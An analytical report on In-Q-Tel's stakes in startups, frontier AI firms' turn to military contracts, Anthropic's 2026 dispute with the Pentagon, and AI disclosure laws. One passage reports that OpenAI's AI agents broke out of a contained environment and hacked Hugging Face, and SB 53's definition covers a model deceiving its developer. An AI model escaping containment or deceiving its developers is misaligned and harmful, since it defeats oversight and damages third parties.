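People who praise In-Q-Tel and people who distrust it both tend to say that it gives intelligence agencies access to startups. "Access" can mean using a product early, influencing its design, having contact with the company's staff, or seeing the data that the company's other customers put into the product. The evidence for each is very different.

| Kind of access | Palantir | Keyhole |
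|---|---|---|
| Early use of the product | Documented: analysts' tests and a trial inside the CIA | Documented, by In-Q-Tel's account: use in Iraq within weeks |
| Influence on design | Documented in detail by the founders | Likely, since the company was building for the mapping agency, but without public detail |
| Contact with staff | Documented: over 300 meetings, and later the hiring of former users | Likely during the work for the agency, but without public detail |
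| Sight of other customers' data | Suspected by critics; no evidence | Suspected by critics; no evidence |

Early use is the least controversial kind. Any large customer might try a product before buying it, and the agency learns what the software can do but not necessarily how the company works.

A customer's influence on design lasts because features stay in the product after the customer leaves. The best-documented influence on Palantir was toward tighter controls on who could see which data. Intelligence agencies want such controls to protect their secrets, and privacy advocates may want them for other reasons. The software also made it much easier to search across previously separate databases, so an official who misuses it can search far more data than before, although the search leaves a trace.

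The design of Palantir's product also made customers dependent on the company. According to a review in The American Spectator of Michael Steinberger's book on Karp, an organization that has arranged its data in Palantir's structure finds it prohibitively complex to change suppliers. The state, which helped shape the product, may now find it hard to stop using it.

Palantir went from working with government staff to hiring them. By 2012, most of its employees who worked on high-priority security threats for customers had used the software in the military or the intelligence agencies. Michael Leiter, a former director of the National Counterterrorism Center, was a senior counselor. An agency can probably learn more about a company from a former colleague who works there than from a quarterly report. But any contractor can hire former officials, whether or not an agency's venture arm holds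 shares in it.

People worry most about intelligence agencies seeing customer data. In 2012, some progressives asked what would stop an intelligence agency from switching off Palantir's privacy controls. Karp answered that this would take a "world-class software team". Washingtonian pointed out that the NSA had such a team and perhaps also a motive, since it had taken over much of a canceled Pentagon surveillance program but rejected the part that built privacy protections into software. The magazine gave no example of this happening. Even if the NSA did this, it would be misusing data it already held, not gaining access to the files of a police force or a bank that also used Palantir.

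There is no evidence that In-Q-Tel's stake let any agency see other customers' data. Palantir says customers own and control the data they put into its systems. The one documented flow of sensitive data was from the government to a company, when the CIA let a startup that had no contract use secret intelligence in its demonstration.

Much of the suspicion about Keyhole comes from how people tell the story. The CIA's link to In-Q-Tel had been public since 1999, but Truthdig's *How the Government Outsourced Intelligence to Silicon Valley* describes the agency as investing in Keyhole and hundreds of other startups "under the guise of In-Q-Tel". No public evidence shows that the investment let an agency see what users of Keyhole or Google Earth looked at. A secret arrangement would leave few public traces, so the lack of evidence cannot completely rule one out, but neither the 2003 investment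 nor the tiny holding in Google is a reason to believe in one.

### Money, a first customer or a stamp of approval?

Palantir would probably have survived without In-Q-Tel's $2 million. The money came when venture firms were turning the company away, and The American Spectator's reviewer thinks it was well timed and much needed. But Karp says investors spent nearly $40 million before Palantir earned anything, so In-Q-Tel supplied only about 5% of the total. Thiel put in some $30 million over the years, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Leak Reminds Us to Watch Palantir Because It Could Be Watching Us*, and could have covered another $2 million.

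Other investors put about $19 into Palantir for each dollar from In-Q-Tel, more than the $11 average that In-Q-Tel reported in its older slides. But most of that money came from a co-founder, who did not need the CIA's endorsement to invest.

The first sale matters more to Palantir's later growth, but it took years to arrive, and In-Q-Tel did not supply it directly. In-Q-Tel did provide meetings with analysts, which Palantir's founders could hardly have arranged themselves. Those analysts improved the product and later recommended it to others. Cohen told an audience of would-be founders that anyone "crazy enough" to want to work with government should talk to In-Q-Tel. In-Q-Tel describes its own value in the same way, and the founders have no obvious reason to flatter it, since they could have taken the credit for the design.

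The effect of the endorsement is harder to measure. Outside investors led two rounds for Palantir in 2006, of $7.5 million and $10.5 million, after the pitch to In-Q-Tel. The CIA's interest may have reassured them, but the timing does not show that it did. Founders of other In-Q-Tel companies have described the effect more directly. Bill Anderson of Oculis Labs, which made software to hide screens from onlookers, told Fortune that the investment "puts a little halo around the company" and made government clients more comfortable. Amir Abolfathi, whose company made a microphone worn in the mouth, said the investment gave him the sense that somebody was interested, though he could not tell who.

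Palantir had other people to vouch for it. Richard Perle, the former chair of a Pentagon advisory board, introduced Thiel and Karp to John Poindexter, the retired admiral who had run the canceled surveillance program, and Karp counted the former CIA director George Tenet as a friend. With these contacts, Palantir might have reached some analysts without In-Q-Tel, though perhaps it would not have gotten 300 meetings. An unknown startup with no rich founder and no friends in Washington would have needed In-Q-Tel's money and endorsement more.

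Intelligence backing seems to have helped Keyhole most by providing an early customer, because the mapping agency had a use for the software almost at once. This helps explain how the software got to Iraq, but not why Google wanted the company a year later. Google turned the software into a product for the general public, to whom a Pentagon recommendation didn't matter.

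## Do companies turn toward military and police work after taking the money?

Dual-use drift is a company's gradual move from civilian customers toward military, intelligence or police ones. Some companies that In-Q-Tel backed have made that move, and critics tend to blame the investment. If they are right, a state that buys shares in an AI developer will probably change what the developer's models are used for. Otherwise, keeping the state out of the company won't prevent the drift.

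An intelligence investor picks companies whose products already suit intelligence agencies, so it is hard to tell whether its money causes them to turn toward military work. Suppose 20 of 100 startups will end up selling to the military no matter who funds them, and the investor picks ten companies, eight of them from those 20. Five years later, eight of its ten companies (80%) have military customers, compared with 12 of the other 90 (13%). The investor caused none of this 67-percentage-point gap. If it also pushed one of its two remaining companies into defense, the gap would grow to 77 points, but only ten of those points would be due to the investor.

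Better evidence would be a company that had a written civilian plan before the investment and changed it because the investor or an agency asked it to. A comparison with similar companies that had no such investor would also help. It also matters which part of the deal changed the company. If In-Q-Tel's work programs and introductions cause the shift toward military and police work, rather than its shares, a government could have the same effect by placing an order.

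The answer also depends on what is counted, since a company's government sales can grow fast, as Palantir's have, without rising as a share of its revenue. Total sales are the better measure of how much government work a company does, but their share of revenue is more useful for judging what it depends on.

### Dataminr and the owner of the tweets

Dataminr scans public posts on Twitter (now X) and sells alerts about breaking news. Its customers in 2016 included the publisher Dow Jones and the World Health Organization. In-Q-Tel had invested in it, and according to IBTimes UK's *Twitter blocks US intelligence agencies from accessing real-time analytics service Dataminr*, intelligence agencies reportedly got access to the service as a result. Twitter owned about 5% of Dataminr and let no other company resell information from the full live feed of public tweets.

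In May 2016 the Wall Street Journal reported that Twitter had cut US intelligence agencies off from Dataminr, a service that mines posts. ABA Journal's *Twitter reportedly bars US intelligence agencies from service that mines posts* says Dataminr had quickly alerted the agencies to the terrorist attacks in Paris and Brussels. The Journal's anonymous sources thought Twitter was worried about appearing too close to the agencies. Twitter's spokesperson told the national security blog emptywheel, which published *CIA’s Idea of Digital Innovation* (2016), that this was a long-standing policy and not a new decision. Twitter also told Threatpost that it had never authorized anyone to sell its data to a government for surveillance, although the Wall Street Journal reported that the access ended after a test program arranged by In-Q-Tel.

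These accounts are compatible. Twitter may have tolerated the test, or not known much about it, and then refused to let it become a regular contract.

Dataminr is good evidence that In-Q-Tel can bring intelligence work to a company with plenty of other customers. But the intelligence agencies got access through a test program, which an agency can arrange without owning shares in the company. Twitter, which owned 5% of Dataminr, then ended that access. It didn't need its shareholder votes to do so because it controlled the data that Dataminr's product depended on.

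Twitter's refusal had limits. Digital Trends reported that Dataminr was thought to still hold a $255,000 contract with a federal department. On August 26, 2016, less than four months after the news broke, the Pentagon announced plans to give Dataminr a one-year, $13.1 million contract, without competition, for alerts based on the full Twitter feed. The Pentagon's intelligence chief nonetheless told a Senate hearing that, as far as he knew, Twitter's position on cooperating with the intelligence agencies had not changed (emptywheel, 2016).

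Twitter apparently distinguished between intelligence agencies and a military office that wanted early warning of an attack. The distinction may be sensible, but it is hard for outsiders to monitor because the Pentagon has its own intelligence agencies. The planned contract was about fifty times larger than the one Dataminr had reportedly kept, and it came through an ordinary purchasing office.

### Geofeedia and the protests

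Geofeedia, another In-Q-Tel company, let customers draw a shape on a map and see the public social media posts that came from inside it. In October 2016 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of California published police records showing that Geofeedia had marketed this service to police for monitoring demonstrations. Its sales material mentioned the protests in Ferguson, Missouri, after a police officer killed Michael Brown, and those in Baltimore after Freddie Gray died from injuries suffered in police custody. Geofeedia said police in Baltimore ran photos from social media through facial recognition software to find people with outstanding warrants and arrest them in the crowd.

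Facebook, Instagram and Twitter had given Geofeedia access to data. Facebook and Instagram ended that access after the ACLU told them its findings, and Twitter did so when the ACLU published the records. The next month Geofeedia laid off about half its staff.

In-Q-Tel's investment does not explain Geofeedia's police work well. Hundreds of local forces and public safety agencies paid for the product from their own budgets, and the CIA had no obvious use for a county police department's monitoring of a protest march. A product that finds social media posts by location would appeal to police whoever had funded its development.

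The case also shows how much a supplier's ability to restrain a customer depends on somebody else finding the problem. Twitter said it had long opposed the use of its data for surveillance, but it acted against Geofeedia only after the ACLU had obtained and read the police records. Once the platforms acted, they damaged Geofeedia's business within weeks, because it could not get the posts anywhere else.

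### AI companies that moved without an intelligence investor

OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI offer a comparison with Dataminr and Geofeedia because no public record shows In-Q-Tel or a similar fund holding shares in these leading American AI companies, although In-Q-Tel keeps some of its investments secret. Some of the four have foreign sovereign funds as shareholders, but a Gulf fund has no obvious reason to push a company toward the Pentagon. All four still took military contracts, and OpenAI and Google dropped rules against military uses before doing so.

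| Company | Earlier limit | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Terms of service banned use for "military and warfare" | Removed the ban in January 2024 |
| Google | Principles ruled out weapons and some surveillance | Removed both commitments in February 2025 |
| Anthropic | Usage policy restricted many government uses | Relaxed most limits for national security users from 2024, but still banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare |

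Google's old rule barred technologies whose main purpose "is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people", according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). Meta opened its downloadable Llama models to American defense agencies and contractors in November 2024.

Afterward, on July 14, 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI worth up to $200 million each. The companies were to build "agentic" systems, which carry out a series of steps on their own, for military, intelligence and office work.

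The Intercept sued for the contracts and got more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted. All four companies agreed to build prototypes that would improve "military advantage" or military decision-making. They also agreed to brief the Pentagon on how their models performed and where the technology was heading, and to forecast the risks of future models. They would send engineers and policy staff to simulated crises. In return, they could receive military test data and briefings on operations and threats.

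As a customer, the Pentagon thus secured a promise of advance warning about what future models might do, which a venture investor's usual information rights do not include. It is unclear how useful these warnings will be. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told the Intercept that the companies' risk forecasts had contained little evidence and that companies judging their own products have a conflict of interest.

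The money alone can't explain the change. The four awards were capped at $200 million each, so they total at most $800 million over two years, about 0.3% of what private investors put into American AI in 2025. OpenAI also dropped its ban on military use a year and a half before the awards. The companies may have expected larger contracts later, wanted the government's goodwill or feared that a rival would become the military's standard supplier. Some of their leaders may have come to believe that democracies should have the best military AI. Public evidence doesn't show how much each reason counted, but any of them could apply to a company in which the state owns no shares.

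### Anthropic's two remaining limits

Anthropic was already doing a good deal of military work when its dispute with the Pentagon began. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the history. American defense and intelligence agencies had used its model, Claude, since 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security users. After an 18-month check, the Pentagon cleared the company to support top secret projects. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms allowed the military to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. The two bans in the table were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts and had no technical means of enforcing the bans.

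In fall 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude as a condition for offering it on GenAI.mil, the department's own AI platform. On January 9, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered similar wording added to every Pentagon contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept two, which covered killing without human control and surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human control, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

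The Pentagon held that the military decides how to fight, within the law, and that no supplier should have a veto. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for it, also worried that Claude might stop working during an operation. He said Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon at a December 2025 meeting to call the company in real time if it needed an exception to one of the bans. Michael was also alarmed when an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. According to press reports described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the contractor was Palantir and the operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use.

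The Pentagon had good reason to reject calling a company for permission during an attack, which would be unworkable. But its alternative, a promise to do only what is lawful, also has a weakness. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* reviews national security law and concludes that the existing limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons have wide loopholes, and that the Pentagon can change many of the rules itself.

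On February 24 Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he said, he would label it a supply chain risk, meaning a supplier whose products could endanger military systems, and bar it from working with the Pentagon or its partners. Alternatively, he might treat the company as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits.

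Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products and gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase them out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply chain label and declared that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. The formal designation followed on March 3, under two laws. On March 4, Michael sent Amodei new contract language with the message "I think we are very close here."

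More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the measures. The company estimated that the measures, if they remained fully in place, could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged the measures in two courts, which reached different results because the cases involved different laws. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California blocked the measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticizing it in public. She also found no basis for the claim that Anthropic could tamper with Claude once the Pentagon was running it. Each new version is a separate model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before use.

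On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., voted two to one to uphold the other designation. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the opinion, the 2018 law behind it covers anyone who might manipulate a product so that it fails to work. The judges accepted that Anthropic meant well, but held that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." They replied to the point about tampering that the Pentagon would eventually need new versions, which Anthropic would train. They also found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulation.

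In her dissent, Judge Karen Henderson read the law as aimed at deception and sabotage, not at a contractor that openly enforces limits on how customers use its product. She warned that under the majority's reading, Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Her warning is relevant to drift because a company that expects such a label has a reason to drop its limits before anyone asks.

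For now, the Pentagon can exclude Anthropic. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) notes that Lin's August ruling also blocked Trump's ban across the government and Hegseth's ban on contractors dealing with the company. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending on November 20.

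### What the Pentagon could do without shares

The Pentagon used its power as a customer and the state's public powers in the dispute, and neither came from ownership. As a customer, it could demand different terms and take its business elsewhere, and Lin agreed that it was free to choose its suppliers. This commercial pressure was enough to make Anthropic drop most of its limits, and the Pentagon quickly signed follow-up agreements with OpenAI, Google and xAI for use on classified networks. The designation, the ban across the government and the threat to compel supply all drew on public powers that no private customer has. The dispute is therefore better evidence of what a government can get as a customer than of what customers can get in general.

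OpenAI reportedly closed its Pentagon deal on February 27, the day Anthropic's deadline ran out. OpenAI says the agreement forbids mass domestic surveillance, the direction of autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. If so, the Pentagon accepted terms from OpenAI close to those it had refused from Anthropic. However, Astral Codex Ten found little public evidence that OpenAI's terms added much to existing law. The new contract also lets OpenAI engineers work inside military commands.

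In a document that The Intercept (2026) obtained, the Pentagon also asked OpenAI for a version of the company's technology with "minimal refusal rates", meaning one that seldom declines requests. OpenAI said that the document was an early draft, that it rejected the phrase, and that the final contract does not include it. The Intercept had requested only final contracts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft.

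Anthropic's position resembled Twitter's in 2016. Palantir's Maven system, which the military uses for targeting among other things, relied on Claude much as Dataminr relied on tweets. But the Pentagon could switch to other AI models, while Dataminr had no substitute for Twitter. By September 10, Michael told reporters, the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified work off Anthropic's models, including all the Maven work. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent 2026) reports that he called it a mistake to have relied on a single model, whichever company made it. With several suppliers, one company's refusal will be even less of an obstacle next time, unless the others refuse too.

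### How much is left for equity to explain

A small stake in Anthropic would have carried few votes and given the Pentagon little extra bargaining power. A government observer at board meetings might have learned how firmly the directors supported the two bans, which would have helped the Pentagon in the negotiations. But the government would also have borne some of the cost of its own measures. If those measures had reduced the company's value by $5 billion, a 2% stake would have lost $100 million.

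Equity probably matters more at small companies. The best example here is Dataminr's test program, which supports the modest claim that the investor gave the company a way into intelligence work, though the company had other routes to government customers. Geofeedia is even weaker evidence. Among frontier AI developers, the move toward military work has so far come through contracts, competition and political pressure, with no visible help from an intelligence investor. Sakana AI, which In-Q-Tel has backed, also plans defense work, but many developers without such a backer already do it, so its plans are weak evidence of a shareholder's influence.

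There would be much better evidence that state funding causes this shift if a developer dropped its limits on military and police work only after a state fund invested, while its rivals kept theirs. OpenAI and Google dropped their limits with no such fund involved, and Anthropic kept two of its limits under more pressure than a small shareholder could apply.

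## What is kept secret, and who checks?

In-Q-Tel has been open about its link to the CIA since 1999, but it does not disclose every company it backs. In 2016 it said it had made about 325 investments. The Wall Street Journal's *CIA’s Venture-Capital Firm, Like Its Sponsor, Operates in Shadows* (2016) reported that In-Q-Tel had not announced more than 100 of them. People familiar with the deals said some were kept secret for national security and others because the startup didn't want its financial ties to intelligence known.

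The first reason is easy to defend. If a foreign spy service learns that In-Q-Tel has backed a maker of tiny radios, it knows what to look for. The second reason mainly protects the startup's sales. Customers who would object to such a shareholder can't object to one they have never heard of. (Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines that the CIA secretly owned, is the extreme case.)

Even when the investment is public, the product's buyers may stay secret. In 2009, In-Q-Tel backed a microphone worn in the mouth. An executive who sells it told Fortune (2025), "I’m not selling it to anybody who I can say I’m selling it to."

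The Intercept's *In Undisclosed CIA Investments, Social Media Mining Looms Large* (2016), based on a document the site obtained, named 38 companies that In-Q-Tel had funded but not publicized. Many had no obvious connection to spying. Docker and Databricks made tools for ordinary software teams, Rocket Lab launched small satellites, and Voltaiq analyzed batteries. But four mined social media, including Dataminr and Geofeedia, which both became controversial within six months. A third, PATHAR, made a program the FBI used to look for signs of radicalization. In-Q-Tel declined an interview. Only one of the four companies replied, and its marketing director confirmed the investment but could not discuss the relationship.

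The Oakland police were a Geofeedia customer. A protester in Oakland whose posts Geofeedia had collected could learn about the company's intelligence investor only because someone had disclosed the document.

### Trustees with a stake in the outcome

Many of In-Q-Tel's trustees work in the industry it invests in. The Wall Street Journal found that nearly half of the 12 trustees had a financial connection to a company In-Q-Tel had funded. On at least 17 occasions, In-Q-Tel invested in a business with a financial link to a trustee, and in three of these the trustee sat on the company's board. Three trustees had less direct links through their jobs at larger venture firms, which already held shares in at least 13 businesses when In-Q-Tel invested in them.

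The clearest case is Forterra, a virtual reality startup that was short of money. Charles Boyd, a retired Air Force general, joined the boards of both Forterra and In-Q-Tel in 2006. He recommended the company to In-Q-Tel but took no part in the decision, and In-Q-Tel invested the next year. Forterra closed in 2010, and its investors took heavy losses. Boyd said he received only $5,000 as it was shutting down. Another company with an In-Q-Tel trustee on its board bought what was left.

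Peter Barris had more at stake because he helped run New Enterprise Associates, a large venture firm that already owned part of the data storage company Cleversafe when In-Q-Tel invested in 2010. His firm later raised its share to 25%, and he joined Cleversafe's board. The company sold for $1.3 billion in 2015. Barris did not recommend In-Q-Tel's investment or vote on it. He told the Journal that he had suggested companies connected to his firm at least three times and that In-Q-Tel had turned them down.

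In-Q-Tel replied that it needs people with industry connections to find good technology, and that some trustees are so involved in the industry that ties are hard to avoid. Trustees may recommend companies in which they have an interest, but they must disclose it to In-Q-Tel and the CIA and then stay out of the review and the vote. In-Q-Tel said Boyd's was the only case in which it had funded a company recommended by a trustee who sat on that company's board. A CIA spokesman said the safeguards had worked well. Ronald Gilson, a law professor at Columbia, thought the dilemma was real, since people without commercial ties to the industry "are not much use".

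The Journal's findings show that trustees could have gained from In-Q-Tel's investments, but not that In-Q-Tel chose worse companies as a result. The 17 investments with links to trustees are about 5% of the 325, and a board of technology investors would have some links by chance. Recusal also offers limited protection, because the other trustees know whose company they are voting on. More importantly, the Journal could count only the links it could find. If In-Q-Tel never announces an investment, outsiders can't check whether a trustee had an interest in it.

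### Who can look inside In-Q-Tel

Anyone can read In-Q-Tel's tax returns. When the CIA introduced the firm, it cited these public filings to help assure people that In-Q-Tel was not a front company. *The CIA's venture capital firm has been busy lately* (Dugan, 2021) reports from the 2020 return that In-Q-Tel had $625 million in assets and paid its chief executive over $2 million. In-Q-Tel had also paid $1.6 million for development work to Wickr, an encrypted messaging company that did not appear on its website. Such discoveries depend on luck, because a nonprofit has to name only its five highest-paid outside contractors, and a smaller work program can easily go unnoticed.

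The Freedom of Information Act probably does not cover In-Q-Tel, because the Act applies to federal agencies and In-Q-Tel is not one. In Forsham v. Harris (1980), the Supreme Court held that a private organization does not become an agency by taking federal money, unless the government supervises it almost day to day. A requester could point to the Journal's report that In-Q-Tel runs almost all its investment decisions by the CIA. The CIA's early account said that deals did not need its approval. Both statements can be true if In-Q-Tel consults the CIA but the CIA has no veto. Even for records held by agencies, the Office of Government Information Services' *Using FOIA to Access Intelligence Community Records* (2024) says that requesters must first work out which of 18 intelligence agencies has them.

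People can also ask the CIA for its own records about In-Q-Tel, but three requesters were unsuccessful. The CIA (2009) refused by letter to accept a request about In-Q-Tel's actions "in its current form". Stanton (2012), in *In-Q-Tel Investments*, asked for a list of the companies In-Q-Tel had funded, with approximate amounts. That request seems clear, but the request log shows that the CIA rejected it as too vague, burdensome or otherwise unprocessable.

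The third request concerned Keyhole, the mapping company behind Google Earth. Levine (2015), in *FOIA Request F-2015-01753*, asked for the CIA's correspondence with Keyhole, and with Google about Keyhole. The CIA answered that it could "neither confirm nor deny" that such records existed, because their existence was secret. Levine appealed and attached In-Q-Tel's announcement of the investment, published twelve years earlier, in June 2003, in which an official of the Pentagon's mapping agency praised the software. The CIA could argue that a public investment does not make its letters to the company public, but that would support withholding the letters, not refusing to say whether any exist.

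Two kinds of overseers can see secret records. The first is the CIA's inspector general. According to the CIA's history of the office, Congress made it independent in 1989 and required it to audit the agency's programs, which would include the money paid to In-Q-Tel. The director can stop an audit to protect vital national security interests, but under *50 USC 403q* (since renumbered) must give the intelligence committees of Congress the reasons within seven days. The inspector general oversees only the CIA, while In-Q-Tel now works for many other agencies too.

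The congressional intelligence committees authorize the intelligence budget in a classified annex. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* says the annex has the force of public law, even though the public cannot read it. The main intelligence budget request for 2027 is $81.9 billion. In-Q-Tel's public funding of around $100 million a year would be about 0.12% of that, so members could easily overlook it. Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026) reports that this year's House bill criticizes the "opaqueness" of some of the agencies' budget papers.

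### What an AI developer has to disclose

AI developers used to decide for themselves what to publish about the dangers of their models, but several laws now set a minimum. One is California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026. Its heaviest duties fall on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These duties concern catastrophic risk, roughly the risk that a model contributes to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

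A large developer must publish a safety framework every year. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains that the framework must describe how the company identifies and reduces catastrophic risks, including those from using a model internally before release. When the developer releases a new model, it must also publish a transparency report. The report summarizes the company's risk assessments, their results and whether outside evaluators took part, according to ZwillGen's *Artificial Intelligence*.

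Companies must report critical safety incidents to Cal OES, the California governor's emergency services office, but the state's public records law does not apply to these reports. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a company must report within 15 days of discovering an incident, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Cal OES may share the reports with legislators, other state agencies and the federal government after weighing trade secrets and national security.

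SB 53's definition of an incident is narrow, mostly requiring that somebody has died or been hurt, or that a model has deceived its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. In 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a contained environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state did not think this met the threshold. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, said Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed his earlier, stricter bill.

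New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, as the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold, 10²⁵ operations in training, compared with 10²⁶ in California. Developers of models above the EU threshold must test them, assess and reduce the most serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could fine developers for breaching these duties from August 2026. Most of this information goes to officials, who must keep it confidential, so the public doesn't necessarily learn more in Europe than in California.

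California may soon require more. *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (Kuang, 2026) reported in September that the governor had told state agencies to develop safety regulations. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) set out the resulting proposals on November 18. The proposals, none of which is law yet, include wider incident reporting, mandatory independent testing during training as well as before release, and a state power to order an emergency shutdown.

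### The exemptions for national security

SB 53 lets a developer redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer decides what to redact, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the protected information, and keep the full version for five years. A state official could therefore compare the two versions later, but readers can't check the redactions when the document is published.

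A second, less visible exemption is in the law's definition of catastrophic risk, which leaves out the federal government's lawful activity. If an intelligence agency lawfully uses a model to attack foreign computers, the developer does not have to assess that use as a catastrophic risk, however much damage it might do.

The EU AI Act excludes AI systems that companies sell or governments use exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. A system that also has civilian customers is still covered. Most frontier models have both military or security customers and civilian ones, so the exclusion mainly applies to special versions for governments.

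Employees might notice a company hiding too much behind these exemptions, but SB 53 protects only some of those who speak up. Winshell (2025) found in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. The protection specific to this law now covers staff whose job is to deal with the risk of critical incidents, so an engineer on a government contract who stumbles on a problem may not be covered.

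### One dangerous finding, three companies

Suppose a developer's testers find on March 1 that an unreleased model can break into a common type of server without human help. The developer plans to release the model on June 1, after training it to refuse requests to do so.

If the company has no state investor, the testers tell management, and nobody else might hear about the result for a while. The 15-day reporting deadline does not start, because a test result is not a critical safety incident. If staff are already using the model for their own work, the company should cover the danger in the summary of internal risks that it normally sends to Cal OES every three months. The public gets a summary on June 1, probably without the technique. If the company also sells the model in Europe, the AI Office can demand the tests behind the summary. If the company shelves the model, the public may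 never find out. The company has good reason to warn the maker of the server software, but SB 53 does not require it to.

If a passive state investor held 2% of the company, all these duties would stay the same, since neither law depends on who owns the shares. On the terms the US government accepted at Intel, with no board seat or information rights, the investor would learn nothing extra. The finding wouldn't appear in quarterly accounts either. But if the investor had a board observer, and management took the problem to the board on March 10, a government representative would know about it 83 days before the public.

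The observer's contract determines what happens next. A strict confidentiality clause could stop the observer from telling even the government's own AI regulator, which is a problem if the state is both owner and regulator. A looser clause might let an intelligence venture arm tell its client agencies, which might want to use the attack themselves. If the stake is undisclosed, nobody outside knows to ask what the observer learned or who was told.

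An intelligence agency has ordered its own version of the third company's model, which is tested on a classified network. The agency and the company's cleared staff learn the result at once, but those employees would commit a crime if they told Cal OES, the press or a colleague without clearance. The EU Act doesn't cover a version built only for national security, and SB 53's exception for federal activity excludes much of this version's use. That leaves oversight to the agency's inspector general and the congressional intelligence committees. Federal law requires agencies to keep the committees informed of their activities, but someone first has to recognize that one test result among thousands deserves the committees' attention.

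The public keeps some protection in this case because a classified version usually starts from a commercial model. If the commercial model has the same ability, the company must assess it in the ordinary way. Uncleared staff can run their own tests on the commercial model and may find the danger themselves. They might also miss it, and colleagues who know of it only from secret work can't tell them.

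Classification keeps far more people uninformed than a shareholding does. The shareholding matters mainly if it comes with a work program that brings the company into classified work.

### The case for secrecy

Some findings ought to stay secret for a time. If the developer published its method of breaking into servers on March 1, criminals could use it before anyone had repaired the software. Governments and companies have long handled software flaws by telling the maker first and the public later. This delay is more important when an AI model finds the flaws, because it might find hundreds at once.

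Cleared overseers can also see what no transparency report will contain. They can read the unredacted tests, question the staff who ran them and ask what an agency did with the results. Rick Crawford, the chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, argues that the committee has a heightened duty to do this rigorously because the public cannot see the work. This is a serious argument for classified models, which realistically would have no oversight if it could not be done in secret.

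Oversight of secret work succeeds only if the overseers are told in time and understand what they are told. The intelligence community's own inspector general doubts that they can count on being told in time. Fox (2026), in *Statement for the Record*, told the House committee in June that the question was whether inspectors general and the committees "can learn the truth in time to act". Understanding the information takes expertise, and a legislator who reads about a dangerous model in a secure room can't call a university specialist to ask whether the tests were any good.

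Much of the disagreement disappears if a company discloses a danger but withholds the details that would let others cause it. It could tell the public in March that a model had crossed a danger threshold for hacking, and withhold the method until the software was safe. SB 53 mostly leaves this choice to the company. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) describes the law's approach as trusting developers to manage their risks and disclose the evidence, while giving government bodies the power to verify it. The paper calls for California to build up its capacity to evaluate models and to make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents.

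California has also begun to set up a third kind of overseer. SB 813, which Newsom signed this year, creates a framework for independent organizations that assess AI models, and AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence. An auditor could read the full tests and publish only a verdict. For a classified model, the auditor would need a security clearance, and the government would decide who gets one.

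## Which AI developers already have a state as a shareholder?

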